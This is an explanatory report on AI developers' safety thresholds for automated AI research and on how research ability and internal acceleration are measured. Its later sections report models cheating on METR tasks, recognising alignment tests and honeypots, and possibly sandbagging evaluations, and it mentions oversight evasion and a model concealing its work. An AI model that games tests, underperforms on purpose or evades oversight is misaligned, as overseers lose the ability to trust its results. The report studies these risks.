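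Google puts this level in the same category as the two for AI R&D because it sees them as successive stages of risk. Misalignment may start to matter once a model can evade basic oversight. At the higher levels, a model's research ability makes several dangers worse. A misaligned model that does AI research could affect future models, someone who steals a model could use it to build something more dangerous, and society could have too little time to adapt. Google therefore describes research ability as a factor in several other risks, and worries that it could reduce society's ability to manage AI.

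Combining AI R&D and misalignment also affects which uses of a model Google examines. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google requires protections against misuse only before releasing a model externally. For AI R&D and misalignment, it must also judge the risk acceptable before using a model internally in high-risk ways, because a misaligned model can do harm without being released. The internal requirement suits automated research, which takes place almost entirely inside the company.

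But the stealth level is a poor substitute for an early warning about AI R&D, because it doesn't measure research ability. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's High level. A model that made every researcher far more productive but was bad at evading oversight wouldn't reach any level in this category until AI progress as a whole had substantially accelerated.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

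The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 differed widely. Companies revise them often, so some of the wording may be out of date.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, had a threshold for automated AI R&D. A model would cross it if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. This threshold is close to Google's automation level. Amazon's framework had no lower level for partial automation and no measure of the rate of progress. Microsoft's framework from the same month included AI R&D under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help. Because this definition emphasizes what a model can do by itself, a model that greatly sped up human researchers would not necessarily count.

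Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for AI R&D. xAI's August 2025 framework addressed loss of control by testing how often a model lies, but it set no threshold for automated research. xAI's omission matters more now that Elon Musk says people are less and less involved in improving the company's models.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, included "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among the risks it assessed in July 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make some of the strongest models that anyone can download, had not published comparable thresholds by the end of that year.

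### One laboratory under all the definitions

In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers get four times as much done with AI as they did in 2024, while the laboratory's models improve 1.5 times as fast as they used to. People still set the research agenda, and no model could replace a whole team. The fourfold figure is realistic. Anthropic's research staff gave about the same estimate in March 2026, and *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

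| Threshold | What a model or company must show | Does the laboratory cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As helpful as a good engineer assisting every researcher | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | No |
| Google, acceleration | AI use has substantially accelerated progress | Unclear |
| Google, automation | Full automation of any capabilities team at similar cost | No |
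| Anthropic | Replacement of all researchers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of progress | No, unless it expects a doubling |
| Amazon (2025) | Full automation of frontier AI development | No |

The laboratory probably reaches High, because quadrupling a researcher's output is equivalent to adding about three equally productive colleagues, and High requires only one good assistant. OpenAI might still decide otherwise if most of the extra output were code of little value, or if a few teams produced nearly all of it. The laboratory is far from Critical, because a generation of improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 would now take about 13 weeks, and the threshold is 4 weeks.

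Google's acceleration level is the hardest to apply because it depends on what counts as "substantial". The laboratory now makes 18 months of progress every year, which many people would call substantial, but Google could reasonably reserve the word for a larger acceleration. Whether the laboratory crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on its forecast. At 1.5 times its old pace, it has not doubled its progress, but it could still cross the threshold if it expected a doubling and met the other conditions.

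If progress sped up further, to three times the old pace, the laboratory would have passed Anthropic's doubling threshold, provided it met the conditions about causes and further acceleration. It would also be hard to deny that the laboratory had reached Google's acceleration level. It would still be well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The gap between the researchers' output and the laboratory's progress is not strange. Suppose that chips and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and that AI has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms now improve at twice their old rate and computing power grows as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast, the average of 2 and 1. Suppose also that researchers' own work used to take up two-thirds of the time needed to improve algorithms, and waiting for experiments took up the rest. If AI makes the researchers'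 work 4 times faster, Amdahl's law gives:

speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/4) = 2

Under these assumptions, making researchers even more productive has a limited effect. If their work took no time, algorithms would improve three times as fast and overall progress would double, which only just reaches Anthropic's figure. The laboratory would not reach OpenAI's figure of five unless AI also made experiments more efficient or the company got chips faster, so it could stay between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for years.

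The better kind of threshold depends on the danger. If the concern is that governments and safety researchers will run out of time to prepare, the rate of progress matters most, and the imagined laboratory has shortened that time by a third. Output matters more if the concern is that people can no longer check the work that goes into new models, and the laboratory's staff already have four times as much to check. OpenAI's High threshold could detect this problem, while Google and Anthropic would have to rely on their separate thresholds for misaligned models.

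### The case that OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

The strongest public criticism of the Critical level is *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It dismisses the leading indicator because a company would already have an AI better at research than the best people by the time that indicator appeared. That leaves the lagging indicator, which requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means six, a company would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before reaching Critical. The post puts the figure at roughly three years.

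According to the post, this estimate is generous to OpenAI because it assumes that progress jumps straight to five times the old pace and stays there. If the pace instead rises steadily from normal to fivefold over a year and then holds for six months, the company makes three years of progress during the rise and two and a half more during the hold. It therefore reaches Critical after 18 months, with five and a half years of progress made. On the same path, it would reach Anthropic's figure of twice the old pace after three months, with four and a half months of progress made. Measuring the change would add some delay in both cases.

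Two features of OpenAI's framework soften this objection. The High threshold should already have prompted the company to prepare, and OpenAI also requires additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. If its forecasts are good, OpenAI could therefore act before the lagging indicator appears. But OpenAI does not explain in the framework how to make these forecasts, and it ties its strongest measure, halting further development, to reaching Critical.

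The post also objects that OpenAI leaves the main terms undefined. OpenAI does not explain how to decide whether two steps between models are equally large, so it is unclear what would count as another improvement like the one from o1 to o3. A company that releases small updates every month could count several of them as a generation, or none. OpenAI also does not specify how many months "several months" means, and it describes the leading indicator only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent", without giving a test for it.

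The post illustrates how imprecise the measurements are with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms for the first phase of training become more efficient. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the upper bound is about three times the lower. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement uncertainty. This seems overstated, because uncertainty about how fast a trend usually runs is different from uncertainty about whether it has changed. A company would probably notice if it started producing in four weeks what used to take 20. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, which is a problem for Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. OpenAI's higher threshold is easier to recognise but would be reached later.

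Another objection is to a clause about rivals that the post calls an "escape hatch". If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

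The clause makes more sense for weapons than for self-improvement. If a rival's model already helps people make biological weapons, restrictions on OpenAI's model may prevent less harm. But if a rival loses control of a self-improving model, OpenAI is no less likely to lose control of its own, so a second company running the same risk would add to the danger.

The post proposes a simpler rule of halting when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The post chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference, though it calls the number somewhat arbitrary. Horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, so it estimated that the world would have around two years to prepare.

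Such a rule would be much easier to apply than OpenAI's and harder for a company to reinterpret afterwards. But it measures what one model can do, not whether AI is accelerating progress, so it could stop a company whose progress was steady. It would also require tests made of tasks that each take a person two months, which are slow and expensive to build. One commenter on the post wanted an immediate halt. The reply was that people are more likely to accept a future limit.

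The post also calls for an independent body, not OpenAI, to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. It notes that OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, listed outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist has since taken a similar position on enforcement, though not in reply to the post. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that commitments like the Preparedness Framework should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

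## Tests of whether models can do AI research

Any company or outside body that enforces these thresholds needs evidence of what a model can do. Companies usually start by giving the model research tasks and scoring the results. The easiest tasks to score have a fixed goal and an automatic check. Models now do extremely well on many of these, but it is unclear how much that shows about their ability to do the rest of a researcher's job.

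### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same test of how much the model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one, so the model can't gain speed by breaking the code. The score is the original running time divided by the new one. Anthropic reported in its June essay that Claude's score rose from about 3 in May 2025 to about 52 in April 2026, and that a skilled person reaches 4 after four to eight hours.

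These scores depend heavily on how wasteful the starting code is. Suppose the code takes 104 minutes to run and a model cuts this to 2 minutes, for a score of 52. If an engineer had already cut the time to 26 minutes with easy improvements, the same 2-minute program would score only 13. Engineers have usually spent a long time tuning the code for a company's large training runs, so a model has less waste to remove. Large runs also involve coordinating thousands of chips, which a small test hardly does.

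The comparison with a person is also limited. The model's score of 52 is 13 times the person's score of 4, but the person's score is for less than a day's work, and someone who worked for a week would presumably score higher.

### Choosing the next step

Speeding up code takes skill but little judgement about what to work on. Anthropic tested models' judgement using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. These came from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Each model saw only the work up to the detour and suggested a next step. The Claude model that judged the suggestions could see how the session turned out.

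Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the person went wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean a model has better judgement than a researcher. On the 127 moments when the person's choice was strong, the figure was only about 20%.

Together the two results give a rough idea of the remaining gap. If a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model has the better idea in this share of cases:

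0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

This reaches one half when d is about 0.68, so the model's suggestions would be better than the researchers' overall only if the researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

The first result is harder to interpret because the judge had hindsight. The judge had evidence that the person's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. A Claude judge might also favour suggestions from other Claude models. In the check on the 127 strong moves, however, the judge rarely preferred the models' suggestions, which suggests that any such bias is not overwhelming.

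The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because both models were tested on the same moments. It is still modest evidence, since with 129 moments, chance alone could easily move each score by eight or nine percentage points.

### An open problem with a numerical score

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment came closer to a whole research project. A team of Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and decided what to try next.

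Anthropic scored each method between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap, as two human researchers did in about a week, would bring the strong model's score to about 65%. Recovering 97%, as the agents did, would bring it to more than 79%.

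The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80. But the experiment cost only about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked, which is far less than an AI researcher's hourly pay. A company that wants faster progress may not care much whether people would have done as well with ten times as long.

The method's poor transfer to full-sized models is a bigger weakness. Agents that try many ideas against one score may find a method that suits the models and data in the experiment better than it suits the general problem. Human researchers do this too. The experiment also did not test whether the agents could recognise a problem worth 800 hours of work, because people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules.

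### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of progress in such abilities is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to compare AI with people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the attempts for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

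chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half), and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If h is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours when b is 1 and 1 hour when b is 0.5. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be reliable only on fairly short tasks.

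In the table below, the figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI. The central figure for Opus 4.6 and the figure for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's essay. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 20 update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

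| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not given |
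| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

According to Faisal, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025. If the trend held for another year, models would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person ten weeks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. It does not mean that an agent can do two days of an employee's normal work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times are more like new hires than staff who know the project. An experienced employee would probably need less time for an equivalent task, so the horizon would be shorter if measured in that employee's hours.

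An agent with a 50% success rate overall can also succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent repeatedly would help only with the last group. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to pick out the good ones, it would finish only about two-thirds of the tasks.

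### What happens when tests saturate

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Anthropic's essay gives two examples. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Tests often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no correct answer.

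A low score on a good test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least if the testers have tried hard to draw out its best performance. Once models pass nearly everything, the test is too easy for the company to use it to rule out a more dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) already expressed hope for new ways of assessing R&D ability, "especially as current methods saturate".

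METR's time horizons had the same problem. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Its January collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those; the other times were estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 tasks took 16 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say little about the model's upper limit, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

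Small choices in the analysis also matter more with so few hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but made less difference to older ones.

The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

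The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged and revised its collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. A change of about a fifth matters to a company trying to detect whether progress has sped up.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improves at a constant rate would appear to speed up as its horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

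METR responded to saturation by adding much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, presented the new results. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are expensive to check against people because each attempt takes someone weeks. The times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so METR has extended the range of its tests partly by relying more on guesses about how long people would take.

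### Tests closer to the companies' own work

OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, cover a wider range of tasks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code from scratch to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers. In MLE-bench, it enters past data-science competitions and is scored on how often it would have won a medal. OpenAI has also tested models on problems that once delayed its major projects by at least a day. Google has used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems built by METR, which also includes them in its time-horizon tasks.

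Both companies have since published figures on how well models do in real internal work. The OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported in November vary widely by task, from 79% success at checks on training runs to 25% at complex coding for inference software. A single average would not show that an agent able to monitor a training run may be unable to make the finished model run faster.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this internal evidence with benchmarks by estimating the METR-style time horizon of each company's model from its score on an index of general capability. At 80% success, the estimate was 33 times the length of real tasks that OpenAI's model handled at the company, and 41 times for Google's. The post also puts the time horizon of the best model available on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.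 The internal figures must therefore be only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

The twelve-minute figure is compatible with OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, because it requires 80% reliability. A curve like METR's that passes through both results has a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. That is still far below the work week that METR reports for GPT-6 Astra, so on this rough comparison the benchmark overstates performance on real work by about 20 times.

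Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. This matters a lot when the target is an 80% success rate. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks people gave an agent, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but a company's daily work isn't filtered this way. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it, since METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

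Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest, on its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

### What short tasks with fixed goals leave out

Models do better on tests than at work partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. Automatic tests also need answers that a computer can check, so companies tend to test models on the kind of work that is easiest to train them for. Other parts of research are harder to check. For example, a choice of research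 direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results, and said that much more work was needed.

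The first of these tasks is directly relevant to AI R&D, because designing good tests is part of a researcher's job. If models can't yet design a useful evaluation, automated research may not soon solve the problem of saturated tests, and people will still have to build the harder tests that the next models need.

Results on well-defined tasks still matter when a model has poor judgement, because a model that runs experiments quickly can speed up research if people supply the goals. But to estimate how much faster its research will go, a company also has to know how much of the work resembles the test, since the work that the model doesn't speed up limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

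### Cheating and awareness of being tested

Models can also distort a test by cheating, or trying to score well without doing the task. METR reviews agents' attempts for cheating, but it is not obvious how to score the attempts where it finds some. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

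Counting cheating attempts as failures gives the lowest figure. This is the safest figure for judging what the model does honestly, but it may understate what the model can do, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Leaving those attempts out could make the test easier, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it could make a company think a model is further from a threshold than it is. In alignment tests, the worry is that a model that recognises the test will behave better than usual.

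METR's *Notes* from November describe a study in which Uzay Girit and two colleagues had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave). A model that can tell the tests apart could in principle behave well on the alignment tests and hold back on the ability tests.

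A model's ability to recognize tests does not show that it would underperform on them. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence, but several more capable models have followed it. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

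Comparing test results with real work is a partial check for sandbagging. A model that held back on tests but worked normally for the company's researchers would do better at work than its scores predicted. In the comparisons by Naam and Hong, models instead did much worse at work than on benchmarks. This is some evidence against widespread sandbagging on tests of research ability, though it would not expose a model that held back in both places.

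## Measuring acceleration inside the companies

Tests measure what a model can do on prepared tasks, but a company has to examine its own work to find out how much the model speeds up AI R&D. Anthropic counts the code its engineers produce, asks its researchers how much more they get done, and estimates how much of the work Claude now leads. These measures describe the effort that goes into research, so the company still has to convert them into a rate of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed measurements of this kind because benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work, or whether people can still oversee it.

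### Code written per engineer

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's June essay. Newer figures come from the documents for Anthropic's share offering, first filed in October. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September.

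The share of code written by Claude does not show whether engineers work faster. An engineer who has Claude write a program but takes just as long to finish it raises that share without getting more done. Anthropic therefore also tracks how much code each engineer merges per day. That amount hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 8 times in the second quarter and, according to Anthropic's filing, more than 45 times the 2024 average in the third.

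It is hard to believe that engineers became over five times as productive from one quarter to the next, and the essay and the filing may count code differently. If the filing's two figures covered the same code, the tenth that Claude didn't write could be as much as 4.5 times what an engineer wrote in 2024. People surely don't type more code than they did before they had agents, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or Anthropic measures the two figures differently.

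Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Models may use more lines than a person would for the same job. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished piece of work when they could use AI.

Engineers also now produce code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably have assigned someone to them if they had been worth four years of an engineer's time. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

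To measure quality, Anthropic tracks whether Claude finishes a coding session successfully without the user correcting it. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of lines of code, but another Claude model grades the sessions, and the rate can also rise because staff learn which problems to give Claude.

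### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their gain in output from AI, and the median estimate was fourfold. The poll covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude most of the extra tool-building and tidying up, but the answers are still people's guesses about their own output.

METR's early-2025 trial is the main reason to be cautious about such guesses. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, and compared how long the tasks took. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 72 minutes with it and felt like 48, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers had made the same error, their real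 gain would have been about 2.7 times instead of 4. But the developers in the trial had weaker models and little practice with them, so Anthropic's researchers may not have misjudged their speed by the same amount.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026), mainly because many more developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. The developers who gain the most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could no longer measure by how much. A company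 would face the same difficulty if it asked its own researchers to give up AI for a randomly chosen half of their work.

Surveys are easier to run. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. People may spend some of the time they save on less important tasks, which would explain the gap. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR suspects that even these estimates are too high, and its own staff gave lower ones.

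METR's figure for value in March 2026 is half of what Anthropic's researchers reported for output in the same month. Both can be right, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and had organised their work around it. But comparisons between surveys also depend on whether each one asked about speed, output or value.

Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey in its February Risk Report, and METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts the fourfold figure. It suggests surveying employees who have thought carefully about the question, even if they are not a representative sample, and adjusting for low-value tasks that people do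 only because AI makes them easy. It treats the question as worth settling because a true fourfold gain would mean that very capable AI is much closer than its author expects.

### Anthropic's R&D automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D automation index, a measure that depends less on how people feel about their work. It estimates how far Claude has taken over each kind of work that goes into a new model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on agent oversight and computing power use.

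The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It starts at AL0, where AI plays no part, and rises through levels where AI assists people and then collaborates with them. At AL4 AI leads, and at AL5 it works without human involvement. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise.

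*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic builds the index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carry out each kind of task and what part AI plays in it, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

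By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or higher, and none was fully autonomous. So Claude can write nearly all of the code while people still lead about three-quarters of the work, because someone has to decide what the code is for, split up the job and judge the result.

The rise from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly things changed. The scale has discrete levels, and a kind of task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If Claude had been getting steadily better at a hundred kinds of task, and many of them reached AL4 in the same few months, the index would jump even though each ability had improved gradually. Forecasts probably also exaggerate how suddenly things will change. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude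 leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has almost fully automated it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to take over than the first quarter was.

The 26% also cannot be used as the share of work in Amdahl's law. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster (1 / 0.74). But AI also speeds up most of the other 74%, and the index does not measure by how much.

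A percentage like this also depends on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose debugging used to take 20 of a team's 100 hours, and with Claude in the lead it takes people only 2. Debugging is 20% of the work if weighted by the old hours, but 2 out of 82, or about 2.4%, if weighted by the hours people spend now. With the current hours as weights, the more thoroughly Claude automated a task, the less that task would add to the index. The percentage also depends on which records are used. Slack messages and documents contain plenty of coding and analysis but less of the thinking and conversation researchers use to choose a direction, and people still lead most of that.

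The most obvious weakness is that Claude does most of the assessment. Using a separate model as the rater guards against a model approving its own research, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. For example, both might take a confident write-up as a sign that an agent had done the work alone. A newer rater might also apply the levels differently, which would move the index even if nothing in the company had changed. A model with a reason to hide how much it was doing would also be an unreliable source, though there is no sign that this has happened. If people rated a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, they would catch most of these errors, but not deliberate concealment in the underlying research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures, which would help more if they can also check the original records.

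### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026, before the figure of 45 was public, Kwa tried to estimate researchers' serial uplift from the eightfold rise in code. Serial uplift is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything they do, to match the benefit of AI. Having several times as many researchers would be parallel uplift, which is usually worth less because people have to coordinate.

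The simplest version of the estimate assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as reading, thinking and discussion, and that AI helps only with the code:

researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is how many times as much code researchers produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula above assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, is 1. σ measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, and when it is lower, extra code is less useful on its own. Kwa found that changing σ made almost no difference to the estimated uplift. If σ is low, researchers would have moved their time to other work, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. If σ is high, they would have moved time into coding,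 so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. Near σ = 1, the effects on uplift cancel when M is about 7.4 (e²), which is close to 8.

The coincidence does not survive the newer figure. The table applies the same model to both.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Uplift if code output is 8 times higher | Uplift if code output is 45 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
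| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The figure of 3.7 would require researchers to code about 550 times faster, and 12.2 would require them to spend 96% of their time on code. Neither seems likely. Much of the recent code is probably worth far less per line than what people wrote in 2024.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate for the eightfold figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and thought uplift from coding agents was probably above 2. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

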